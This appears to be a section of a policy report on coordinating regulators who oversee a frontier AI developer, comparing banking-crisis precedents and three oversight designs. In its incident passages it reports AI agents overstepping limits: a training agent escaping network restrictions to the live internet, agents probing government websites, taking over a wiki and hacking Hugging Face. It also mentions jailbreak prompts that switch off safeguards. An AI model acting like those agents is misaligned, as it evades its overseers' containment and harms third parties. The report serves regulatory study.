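The danger that a lead authority will shut out other regulators is smaller so far, but the AI Act has a mild version of the circular test at Washington Mutual. A national authority needs good reason to suspect a breach before it can ask the AI Office to investigate ChatGPT, and the best evidence may be in the Office's files or at OpenAI. However, the Office must at least explain a refusal, and privacy and consumer authorities can open cases under their own laws, whereas the FDIC depended on the OTS for almost everything beyond its one examiner.

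Qiao and colleagues found that most of the 24 countries they studied were relatively well prepared in terms of institutions. Besides incident reporting, the clearest weaknesses were in responding to emergencies and sharing information about risks across borders. The study used only public documents, so it may have missed some confidential channels between governments.

### Test results that other regulators can't see

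The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation publish some of their test results but withhold others, either to protect the company or to keep useful details from attackers.

A finding can matter to regulators that haven't been told about it. Suppose the British institute finds a prompt that switches off most of a chatbot's safeguards. Its staff may care mainly about whether the chatbot will help with cyberattacks, but the same prompt might also expose children to sexual content, which concerns Ofcom, or reveal personal data, which concerns the privacy regulator. If the institute shares the finding without the developer's permission, the developer may stop giving it early access to models. If it doesn't share the finding, the two regulators may spend months looking for a problem the institute has already found.

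BCCI's regulators also failed to share intelligence. According to *The Regulators*, the CIA gave the US Treasury information in 1985 and 1986 about BCCI's ownership of First American, but the Treasury did not pass it to the Federal Reserve, which could have acted on it.

Intelligence agencies sometimes write a less secret version of a report for people without a high clearance. A testing institute could do the same by telling Ofcom which safeguard fails and for which users, but not how to defeat it. Ofcom would then have to confirm the failure with its own tests or powers before ordering a change. This would take time, but it would keep Ofcom from acting on evidence it has never seen.

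### The case for sharing less

Developers and security agencies can fairly object that each additional authority that receives sensitive information is another target for spies and criminals. If ten authorities hold the same file and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). A leaked description of how to defeat a model's safeguards could do more damage than the oversight gap that sharing was meant to close.

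Leaks can also make companies less open with regulators. In April 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told Congress that hackers had broken into its officials' emails, some of which described the condition of banks. JPMorgan Chase and BNY reportedly cut back on the information they sent the agency electronically.

The objection to sharing information between regulators is strongest for model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and for detailed attack methods. Regulators rarely need copies of either. The objection is much weaker for the fact that an incident happened, the name of the affected product, or who is already investigating. Withholding these details protects few secrets and leaves other authorities unaware that they have a problem.

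Officials could read the most sensitive documents at the company without taking copies. That lowers the risk of theft but gives whoever holds the files some control over what visitors see. In March 1991 two Federal Reserve investigators flew to Abu Dhabi to examine BCCI's records. The authorities there refused them direct access but sent the categories of files they asked for to their hotel suite. The investigators found vital evidence about BCCI's other secret shareholders in First American, but little of use about Abu Dhabi's own dealings with the bank.

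## What happens to cooperation in an emergency?

In an emergency, authorities have only hours or days to share what they know and agree on a response. The Belgian, Dutch and Luxembourg authorities had worked together for years, but in autumn 2008 they divided the banking group Fortis along national lines within about a week.

### The break-up of Fortis

Fortis sold banking and insurance in Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg, and Belgium's financial supervisor coordinated its oversight. In 2007 Fortis joined two other banks in buying the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, and the next year it struggled to pay for its share. In the last week of September 2008, large clients withdrew their deposits, other banks stopped making overnight loans to Fortis, and it had to borrow from Belgium's central bank, according to the Basel Committee's *Report and Recommendations of the Cross-border Bank Resolution Group*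 (2010).

The three governments first tried a joint rescue. On 28 September they promised €11.2 billion, although each planned to invest in the Fortis bank in its own country. Clients kept leaving, and on 3 October the Dutch government bought the Dutch businesses for €16.8 billion. Belgium then took over almost all of the Belgian bank and agreed to sell three-quarters of it to the French bank BNP Paribas. BNP Paribas also took a majority of the Luxembourg bank.

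The Dutch and Belgian supervisors had long exchanged information, but they disagreed about Fortis's condition and how urgent it was to act. The Basel Committee thought this had complicated the rescue. Formal crisis powers were of limited use because announcing them can frighten more clients or allow a bank's trading partners to cancel their contracts.

The haste also caused legal trouble. In December a Brussels appeal court suspended the sale to BNP Paribas and ruled that Fortis's shareholders had to approve the deals. They voted no, then accepted a renegotiated sale, which closed in May 2009, more than seven months after the rescue began.

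### Why each authority protected its own public

The money to rescue a bank comes from national taxpayers, and national laws on failing banks are designed mainly to limit losses at home. No agreement obliged the three governments to share the cost of saving Fortis. The Basel Committee concluded that even where the law treats a bank as a single entity, each authority is likely to put its own country's interests first in a crisis.

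Suppose saving an entire bank would cost €10 billion and spare country A €8 billion in losses and country B €6 billion. The rescue is worth it for the two countries together, but neither would pay for it alone. If they can't agree on their shares over a weekend, each may prefer to spend less and protect only the local part of the bank, which supervisors call ring-fencing. This can make things worse overall, because money locked up in one country can't help the rest of the group.

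Governments can agree on how to split a financial risk, even under pressure. On 9 October 2008, days after the break-up of Fortis, Belgium, France and Luxembourg jointly guaranteed the borrowing of another bank, Dexia. Belgium covered 60.5%, France 36.5% and Luxembourg 3%. The agreement kept Dexia together for three years, until it needed a second rescue and Belgium bought the Belgian part.

### Crisis management groups

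After 2008, governments wanted authorities to have these arguments before a bank was in trouble. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation for the G20 countries, issued principles on this in 2009 and fuller standards in 2011. Under the standards, the authorities responsible for each of the world's most important banks form a crisis management group to plan for that bank's failure, unlike an ordinary supervisory college, which discusses how a bank is doing.

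The members come from the bank's home country and its most important host countries. They include supervisors, central banks, finance ministries, deposit insurers and resolution authorities, which restructure or close failing banks. They work with three main documents:

- a **recovery plan**, in which the bank sets out how it would save itself, for example by selling a subsidiary;
- a **resolution plan**, in which the authorities set out how they would restructure or close the bank while keeping its essential services running;
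- a **cooperation agreement** for that particular bank, which sets out who would do what and what information they would share, but is usually not legally binding.

In the Basel Committee's 2017 survey, supervisors reported that crisis management groups were the most common forum, or tied for it, for discussing 13 of 14 crisis-planning topics, which included emergency funding and contact lists. Countries that ran both colleges and crisis management groups had made the most progress in preparing for a crisis. But most had no formal procedure for passing information between the two, so a host supervisor that belonged only to the college could miss important plans.

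Most host supervisors believed they had useful information about crisis preparedness, but most rated their contribution to college discussions of it as "limited" or none. Many thought home supervisors had not made clear what they wanted from hosts. Home supervisors complained that they had too few staff to run several groups at once. Hosts are also used to a minor role in ordinary college work, but it matters more in a crisis, when a host that knows little about the banking group's plans has more reason to ring-fence the local bank.

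### The rescue of Credit Suisse

The crisis at Credit Suisse, Switzerland's second-largest bank, tested these preparations in March 2023. Clients were withdrawing their money after years of scandals and losses. Swiss and foreign authorities had prepared a resolution plan that would have made shareholders and bondholders absorb the losses. On Sunday 19 March, the Swiss authorities instead announced that the bank's larger rival, UBS, would buy it for 3 billion Swiss francs.

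The Swiss government used emergency powers to avoid a shareholder vote and promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses. The financial regulator wrote off about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's bonds. That decision took a weekend and, as with Fortis, led to years of litigation. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the write-off had been unlawful, and the regulator appealed.

The Financial Stability Board reviewed the rescue in *2023 Bank Failures*, published that October. It concluded that the crisis management group's earlier work had given the Swiss authorities a workable alternative to the takeover they preferred. It also found unresolved problems, including how to impose losses on bondholders without breaking securities law in other countries, such as the United States. The Board was assessing its own standards, and nobody carried out the resolution plan, so the review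 is only modest evidence that the plan would have worked.

Still, Credit Suisse was an easier case than Fortis. It wasn't divided along national lines, and Switzerland was clearly the home country. The Swiss government carried the public guarantee, so foreign authorities didn't have to agree on how to share the cost. Joint planning probably helped them understand what the Swiss might do, but the case doesn't show that such planning would persuade several governments to pay for a rescue together.

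### How soon must a developer report an incident?

OpenAI has no crisis management group, so authorities depend heavily on the company to tell them when something goes wrong. The table shows the main reporting duties as the EU, California and New York adopted them.

| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
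| EU code of practice, which developers can sign to show how they comply with the Act | Same | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |
| California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| California's SB 53, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A suitable authority, such as the police | 24 hours |
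| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred |

The code's deadlines start when a developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must then send updates on an unresolved case at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The compliance consultant Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that OpenAI signed the code in 2025. Under the code, a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, which encourages openness. Signatories must consider near misses when they reassess a model's risks, but they don't have to report them.

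The US federal government, which is OpenAI's home authority in most respects, has no comparable rule. According to *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), neither the Commerce Department's export-control bureau nor its Center for AI Standards and Innovation can require AI incident reports. In banking, the home authority would normally learn of an incident first and tell the others, but an office in Sacramento or Brussels may have a stronger right than the federal government to be told about an incident at OpenAI.

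After its models hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California in August 2026 to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin 2026, in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Who can stop a model?

Information about a dangerous model is useful in an emergency only if somebody can act on it. Most authorities have more power over a model on the market than over one in training.

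| Authority | Withdrawing a model | Stopping training |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU | No express power; might require safeguards, if the AI Act applies |
| US Commerce Department | Can restrict supply to foreign countries and foreign nationals | No general power |
| EU data protection authorities | Can ban a use of personal data, which may take a chatbot offline | Can ban training on particular personal data |
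| US state attorneys general | Can ask a court to order changes, mainly under consumer law | Would need a court order |
| UK AI Security Institute and US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No power | No power |

Data protection authorities have come closest to stopping training. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to court over X's use of Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed to suspend the practice. But such a measure still lets a developer keep training on other data.

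OpenAI can act much faster than any of these authorities. It now has a central system that can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. No authority in the table clearly has the power to give that order.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A June executive order on testing new models had stated that it created no licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) described the government's approach as licensing in practice.

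The department did not need permission from foreign authorities, and export control law did not require it to consult their AI regulators. It isn't clear whether the department warned any of them before acting, or what it told them afterwards.

Authorities outside the US could do little about the withdrawal, because only the US government could lift the restriction. The EU's AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers. Even with them, it could not have restored access, because the AI Act lets it take a model off the European market but not require a developer to supply one. If a European bank had relied on one of the models to detect fraud, its supervisor could still have checked that the bank had a substitute.

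The withdrawal shows that a home government can act quickly when it wants to. But like the Dutch government in the Fortis crisis, it acts under its own law and answers to its own public. Foreign authorities that want a say, or at least a warning, would have to arrange it beforehand.

### OpenAI's September pause

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached a chatbot on the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's safety case, its argument that the training was safe enough, had assumed this was impossible and that monitoring would catch any successful attempt. The company stopped the run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

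OpenAI widened the halt on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October, presumably counting from when it stopped the first run. It resumed training after a security overhaul (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*).

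OpenAI warned the federal agencies whose websites its agents had visited, including the Department of Education and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Those warnings concerned the summer incidents, not the training run. It isn't clear which authorities OpenAI told about the training run, or whether any of them knew about it before the public did.

OpenAI might not have had to report the incident to anyone. New York's law was not yet in force, and California's and the EU's rules may not have covered the incident either, because of their gaps on unreleased models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes some models in internal use when it assesses the risk that a model might evade oversight. That gives the AI Office some support for looking inside the company, but a model in training may not yet count as in use.

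Even if all the rules had applied, their reporting deadlines would have given authorities very different chances to respond. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 September, New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 23 September and the EU code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach on 25 September. California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 5 October, four days after OpenAI resumed training.

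Foreign authorities could have asked OpenAI for information and looked for signs of the model on networks in their own countries, but it is unclear whether they could have stopped the company from resuming. The US government showed little interest in doing so. President Trump had just agreed with China's president to share information about AI dangers, but he also told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", as Condon reported.

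### What authorities heard about the other incidents

News of OpenAI's other incidents in 2026 reached regulators unevenly. In May, thousands of its agents took over a dormant German wiki for software developers and left about 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the incident publicly only in September, after Reuters had reported it, although unnamed employees said they had known for weeks (Nolan (2026)).

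On 7 September, a Commission spokesperson said that OpenAI had sent an incident report about the wiki (The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026)). Hennis pointed out that the Commission did not say when the report arrived or which rule it came under. He doubted that the wiki takeover met the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, since it caused no obvious serious harm. If he is right, OpenAI reported more than it had to. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI sent the report before or after the press found out.

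In another case, known as RubyGems, the AI Office knew about the incident and was in touch with OpenAI, but had received no formal report (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Informal contact can be enough for one authority to start asking questions, but it is less useful to other authorities, which may never learn about it.

After the attack on Hugging Face, several authorities began asking OpenAI for details, though not quickly:

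- OpenAI disclosed the attack in July.
- California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and announced a subpoena around the start of October. The Federal Trade Commission was reportedly also looking into OpenAI and other developers, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.
- The European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October, and wanted to know, among other things, whether their agents had hit any organisations in the EU. It was still assessing the replies in early December, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

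The Commission was therefore asking, about three months after the attack became public, whether there were European victims. That may be soon enough for a fine but is too late to help a victim stop an attack. Victims can sometimes raise the alarm themselves, because the EU's cybersecurity law, NIS2, requires many important companies to warn a national authority within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. But a company under attack may not know that an AI model is responsible, and the national authority may not think to tell the AI Office.

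### What other fields arrange in advance

Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers' safety policies concentrate on preventing accidents and neglect how organisations would respond together if prevention failed. Mengesha points to public health and nuclear safety, where governments have agreed in advance on much of how they would respond together. For example, countries must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of identifying a possible international health emergency. Nuclear authorities rate accidents on a common seven-level scale, so officials can quickly grasp how serious an accident in another country is.

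Mengesha proposed that developers, cloud companies and government agencies file plans stating what they would do in particular scenarios. A public body would compare the plans and look for gaps. With such plans, the AI Office could have known during the September incident which changes OpenAI would make before resuming training, and OpenAI could have known whom to call. The plans would resemble banks' recovery plans and have the same weakness, because a company or government can abandon its plan in a crisis.

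A common scale would also be harder to write for AI than for nuclear accidents. Nuclear authorities can measure a release of radiation, but when a model briefly reaches the internet, officials could need days to find out whether it copied itself elsewhere or did nothing harmful.

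## How could the oversight of one frontier developer be coordinated?

Experience with banks, privacy regulators and financial suppliers suggests some rules for coordinating oversight of a company like OpenAI. In the table, "strong" evidence comes from a careful comparison of many companies, "moderate" evidence from official investigations or a few well-documented cases, and "weak" evidence mostly from reasoning or indirect measures. Each rating applies to the field the finding comes from, because nobody has tried these rules on a frontier developer.

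| Finding | Design rule | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Four Canadian privacy offices agreed on what OpenAI had done but not on whether it had fixed the problems | Establish the facts together and let each authority decide under its own law | Moderate |
| The WhatsApp and Meta inquiries spent most of their time with the lead authority | Give the lead deadlines and make it show the others its plan early | Moderate |
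| Washington Mutual's main supervisor kept the deposit insurer away from the bank's loan files | Let other authorities inspect if the lead doesn't act, without first having to prove that something is wrong | Moderate |
| BCCI's supervisors formed a college in which nobody was in charge | Make one authority responsible for understanding the whole company | Moderate |
| Banks moved risky lending to countries outside supervisory agreements | Include every place where the developer trains, tests or runs its most capable models | Strong |
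| State and federal examiners rated the same banks differently | Don't let the developer choose its lead | Strong that strictness differs; weaker that companies exploit it |
| Inconsistent rules seem to cost companies more than repeated ones | Resolve contradictory demands before merging forms | Weak |
| Authorities that read the same report miss the same omissions | Have at least one authority run its own tests | Weak |
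| Governments split Fortis along national lines within about a week | Agree before an emergency on who warns whom and who can stop what | Moderate on the problem; weak on the remedy |
| Countries changed their laws so that their securities regulators could join a common agreement | Make the legal power to share information a condition of full membership | Moderate |

Some of these rules conflict. Wide membership makes it harder for a developer to move risky work out of regulators' sight, but bank supervisors may share less information in a large group. A lead regulator may also leave difficult cases to others if it knows they can step in.

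### Existing proposals

Most existing proposals concern the powers of one overseer rather than cooperation among several. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Wills argued that officials should oversee developers much as they oversee banks. A law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submitted to supervision. Supervisors would receive regular reports, observe internal meetings and find out how the company uses unreleased models. At first they might only spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, demand changes or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

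Such supervisors would need a lot of discretion, and Wills acknowledged that they could become arbitrary or too deferential. The full article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, recommends supervision only where no other kind of regulation would work and the goal is important enough to justify the risk. Wills also wanted supervisors to focus on the most serious dangers and leave other matters to other regulators, so someone would still have to coordinate all of these regulators.

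A law must also specify whom it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that it should cover companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing, rather than models trained with a certain amount of computing power. A computing threshold can miss small but capable models, such as OpenAI's o1-mini, which beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold in a 2024 Californian bill. They also warned that states might count computing power differently, so one state's law would cover a model that another's would not.

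Their approach would suit joint oversight because authorities could agree on a list of companies without renegotiating it for every new model. Senator Mark Warner's bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) instead defines a frontier model by how well it performs, or could be modified to perform, tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. That definition is closer to the danger, but authorities might have to test a model and agree on the results before they knew whether the law applied.

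Another idea is continuous supervision, in which a dedicated team follows one company all year instead of examining it at each release. American nuclear inspectors have offices at the power plants they oversee, and in 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the largest banks. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, so a team of 15 to 20 would take up about half of it.

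*From principles to practice* (2025) also bases its case for coordinated international supervision mainly on the scarcity of expertise. Borgogno and Perrazzelli, from Italy's central bank, thought that no authority could handle large language models alone, and that companies might take more risks if they believed officials couldn't keep up. They considered a comprehensive treaty unlikely soon, so they wanted authorities to pool expertise across sectors and borders without waiting for legislators to harmonise their laws. They wrote mostly about how banks and other businesses use AI, but the shortage of experts is at least as serious for authorities that oversee AI developers.

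Mehta proposed a shared incident system for models that developers use internally. Company staff, outside testers and government evaluators would send reports on a common form to a government clearinghouse. It would pass each report to a working group on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. Other countries would run their own clearinghouses with the same form and recognise one another's work. One of the measures for deciding which reports are urgent is a score for how much damage a model could do:

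Score = effective training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are numbers from 0 to 1. A model with 1,000 units of compute, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.01, because it runs in a sealed test environment, scores 8 (1,000 × 0.8 × 0.01). If the developer connects it to many other systems and its reach rises to 0.5, it scores 400. The score makes a sealed model look almost harmless, but OpenAI's September incident began with a model that was supposed to be cut off from the live internet. Mehta therefore added a minimum reach for very capable models, but officials would have little data for setting that minimum.

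Authorities could combine such a system with the registry of emergency plans that Mengesha proposed. One suggested incentive is a bond that a developer would forfeit if it failed to follow its plan.

### Three designs

The three designs below borrow from these proposals. The college depends on consent, the lead overseer on a new statute, and the shared file on laws that let authorities exchange evidence. No legislature can create an overseer for the whole world, so the lead overseer in the table is for the EU, where the AI Office already does some of this work.

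| | Voluntary college | Lead overseer | Shared evidence file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Core: the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the UK AI Security Institute, the AI Office and California. Wider group: privacy, consumer and online-safety authorities, including those of any country where the developer trains or tests models | AI Office; national AI, privacy, media and cybersecurity authorities; non-EU authorities as observers | Any authority or testing institute that oversees the developer and whose national law both protects shared evidence and allows sharing |
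| Chair | The US center, with a foreign deputy; the AI Office if the US stays out | The AI Office, by law | None; a registrar runs the file but has no say in cases |
| Access to models and staff | Whatever the developer agrees to, including quarterly meetings and tests before release | Documents, interviews, inspections and tests, including of models in internal use; consent needed for inspections outside the EU | Joint tests and interviews by agreement; otherwise each member's own powers |
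| Information requests | One joint list each quarter; members can still ask separately | One channel; the lead forwards members' questions within five working days | Members check the file first and ask only for what is missing |
| Decision rule | Consensus on the questions and the shared risk assessment, with a record of disagreements; nothing binding | The lead decides on safety after consulting members; any two members can inspect if it hasn't acted after 30 days, or 3 days after a serious incident | Each authority decides alone |
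| Penalties | Members' own | The lead fines under the AI Act; privacy and media regulators use their own laws | Members' own, with earlier fines on file |
| Security | Members read sensitive files at the company and take no copies of model weights or attack methods | Same, plus background checks and a log of who reads what | All members see the index; only those with a legal purpose see a document; no weights or attack methods |
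| Funding | Members pay their own costs | A yearly fee from the developer | Fees from members, in proportion to their budgets |
| Legal changes | None to start; sharing without the developer's consent needs further agreements or laws | Amend the AI Act to cover internal use, fees, wider sharing of evidence and inspections by other members | Sharing laws in each country, protection for privileged documents, exemptions from public-records laws |
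| National-security bodies | The American and British testing institutes pass on warnings without secret details | Team members with clearance read classified reports; the lead confirms a problem with its own tests before acting | They add an index entry or an unclassified summary |
| Authorities with small staffs | Receive the shared assessment and can add questions | Lend one expert, whom the fee pays for, and receive the team's results | Use evidence that others have gathered |

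The college needs a letter from the developer as well as a memorandum among the authorities. In the letter, the developer agrees to answer the joint list and consents to members sharing the answers with one another. Secrecy laws often allow sharing with consent. A British official, for instance, can generally share information about a business if that business agrees. Relying on consent makes a college quick to set up, but the developer can withdraw its consent as soon as cooperation becomes uncomfortable. The memorandum should therefore commit members to announcing any withdrawal publicly.

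The lead overseer would resemble the one the EU uses for the financial sector's technology suppliers, except that it could order changes directly instead of acting through customers. A joint examination team would monitor the developer all year. If a member authority raised a concern in writing and the lead did not act within the time limit, any two members could inspect the company. Requiring two would prevent a single authority from using inspections to pursue a grudge. The lead could not take over privacy cases, because EU law requires data protection authorities to be independent. Those authorities would help the team establish the facts and then decide the cases alone.

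The shared file suits authorities that don't want a leader. They add each answer, test result and decision unless a law forbids it, and mark whether an authority has checked the information or the company only supplied it. Without that label, the file could spread a company's omissions to everyone who relied on it. The developer could correct a factual error once instead of disputing it with each authority. But, as with BCCI, no authority would be responsible for the company as a whole.

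National-security agencies may learn of a danger first, but a regulator can't easily defend an order in court with evidence the company isn't allowed to see. Warner's bill would give the US National Security Agency (NSA) much better evidence of its own. Developers would have to hand over a model's weights at least 21 days before release or pay at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Privacy and consumer authorities would benefit only if the NSA wrote summaries they could use.

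The shared file benefits small authorities most, and the college exposes them to the least risk. Lending an expert to a lead overseer's team is harder for them, even if someone else pays the salary, because a small office may have only two or three people who understand AI.

### A year at an invented developer

Larkfield is an invented developer with headquarters in California and a European office in Dublin. Six authorities have power over it: the AI Office, Ireland's data protection and media regulators, Ofcom, Canada's privacy commissioner and California's attorney general. All figures in this example are illustrative.

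In February, the American center, the British institute and the AI Office all want to test Larkfield's new model before its release in March. Without coordination, Larkfield prepares three rounds of tests. In the college, it prepares two, because the center and the institute share a round and the AI Office runs its own as a check. With a lead overseer in the EU, Larkfield still prepares three, because the overseer can't bind the Americans or the British. With a shared file, it prepares two, because the British institute reads the American results instead of repeating the tests.

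In April, each of the six authorities has 10 questions for Larkfield. All six authorities ask the same six questions, such as how Larkfield tested its safeguards, and each asks four more that concern only its own law. Without coordination, Larkfield has to answer 60 questions, half of them repeats.

- In the college, the chair asks the 6 common questions and each authority sends its other 4, so Larkfield receives seven requests but only 30 questions.
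- The lead overseer combines the three EU authorities' questions into one request of 18. The other three authorities still send 10 each, for a total of 48.
- With a shared file, one authority asks all 10 questions. The others wait for the answers and then ask 4 each, for a total of 30.

**July: a serious incident.** On 1 July Larkfield discovers that an agent built on the model has broken into another company's network. It tells the AI Office after 9 days and California after 18, missing both deadlines. Without coordination, the remaining authorities read about the incident in the press on day 20. With a college, members have promised to pass on such news within two days, so all six authorities know by day 11. With a shared file, a notice reaches them all by day 10. With a lead overseer, the other EU authorities know by day 10, but those outside the EU learn no sooner than they would without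 one.

Each authority then has five questions about the incident, three of which are the same for all of them. The shared file saves less work this time because three authorities send all their questions at once instead of waiting for another authority's answers.

The AI Office needs 30 days to gather the facts if it starts from nothing, 20 if it can draw on shared evidence, and 10 if a permanent team already knows the company. The office then needs another 5 days to order Larkfield to suspend the agent. Each of the six authorities also decides whether to open a case, but under the lead overseer, Ireland's media regulator leaves the matter to the AI Office.

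In December, 120 days after the suspension order, the AI Office fines Larkfield for its late report. Larkfield gets the same amount of time to defend itself under every design. California's attorney general separately settles with Larkfield over its late report in California.

| Illustrative count for the year | No coordination | College | Lead overseer | Shared file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test rounds before release | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
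| Information requests | 12 | 14 | 8 | 12 |
| Questions in those requests | 90 | 45 | 72 | 51 |
| Formal decisions | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Days from discovery until all six authorities know | 20 | 11 | 20 (10 in the EU) | 10 |
| Days from discovery until the suspension order | 44 | 34 | 24 | 34 |
| Days from discovery until the AI Office's fine | 164 | 154 | 144 | 154 |

With the college, Larkfield receives more requests but half as many questions, so counting requests alone would be misleading. The number of decisions hardly changes, because the authorities still apply different laws. The fine comes only slightly sooner, and a real case would probably take years if the developer contested it.

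These results depend on everyone cooperating. If Larkfield withdrew its consent, the college would lose most of its advantage. If the AI Office ignored the incident report and other members had to wait the usual 30 days before inspecting, they could not start until about day 40, so they need the shorter 3-day limit for serious incidents.

### Capture, dominance, leaks and delay

A permanent team relies on the developer for much of its information and may come to share its point of view. Wills also pointed out that developers can pay much higher salaries than governments. A team from several authorities should be harder to win over, because its members answer to different employers. Governments could limit each member to three years on the team, though it would lose knowledge whenever someone left. They could also ban members from working for the developer for a while afterwards, but that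 might deter the specialists they need.

The team also needs sources other than the company's managers. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool and a channel for reports from businesses that build on developers' models.

In a college with an American chair, the US government could largely control what other countries learn. A foreign deputy who can call meetings and add to the agenda would help. But no memorandum can make the US government reveal what it wants to keep secret, and the Commerce Department can still act alone, as it did in June. Other countries would therefore be unwise to give up their own tests and powers in return for a seat.

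Each additional authority that holds a document raises the risk of a leak, so all three designs keep weights and attack methods at the company. The FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach to private auditors. Under the bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives, a large developer must give its auditor access to the records and staff the auditor reasonably needs, but can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Officials could accept similar terms, as long as the developer couldn't use them to hide a file.

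Consultation can also delay urgent action, so no member of these groups should have to wait for the others in an emergency. A college that met only four times a year could have missed OpenAI's 11-day pause in September. It would need to have an official on call at each authority and to make a few decisions in advance. For example, a privacy regulator might want Larkfield to delete stolen personal data while the AI Office wants it kept as evidence. The two could agree beforehand that the company should lock such data away until both have examined it.

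### If Washington or the developer refuses

The US government currently prefers voluntary arrangements. In August, officials met leading developers about a framework for reviewing models before release, and *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller companies were unhappy with it. The White House planned to show the details only to selected companies, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). This secrecy makes cooperation harder, because a foreign authority that doesn't know what an American review covered can't safely skip its own tests.

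In September, OpenAI and five other companies signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took this as a sign that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the three companies also plan their own standards body, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Such a body could supply useful test results, but its members would be overseeing themselves.

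If the US government stayed out of a college of regulators, the AI Office could chair it. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called in September for mandatory testing and a possible international oversight body, so there may be enough willing members. Those members would lose the American center's tests and probably most American intelligence. The developer might also be less willing to cooperate if its own government wasn't taking part.

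If a developer refused to cooperate with a voluntary college, the college would lose its special access, but its members would keep their legal powers. They could still agree on a common list of questions and send it at the same time, each under its own law. Larkfield could then give most of them the same answers, so the authorities would keep much of the saving. The British institute would be worse off because it has no power to make a developer answer.

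### What could start under present law

Of the three designs, only the college could start now without a new statute. Some of the relationships it needs already exist. In May the US government announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and said it had updated its memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). California could join too, since it has often signed non-binding memoranda with foreign governments on subjects such as climate.

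Members could immediately exchange lists of questions, emergency contacts and any information the developer agreed to let them share. Without the developer's consent, the legal limits on sharing confidential information would still apply, so regulators in Brussels and Sacramento might at first have little to offer authorities elsewhere.

The AI Office could also build a small version of the lead overseer's team, because it can already appoint investigators from national authorities that agree to provide them. It may struggle to find these investigators, since by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their contact point for market surveillance, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). Fees, clear powers over internal use and a right for other members to inspect would all require amending the AI Act.

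In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department much of the role of a lead overseer. State attorneys general who opted in to its reports could also sue, but their suits would pause while the federal government sued over the same violations. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that no authority clearly has today. However, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, so a college of regulators can't count on Congress to strengthen it soon.

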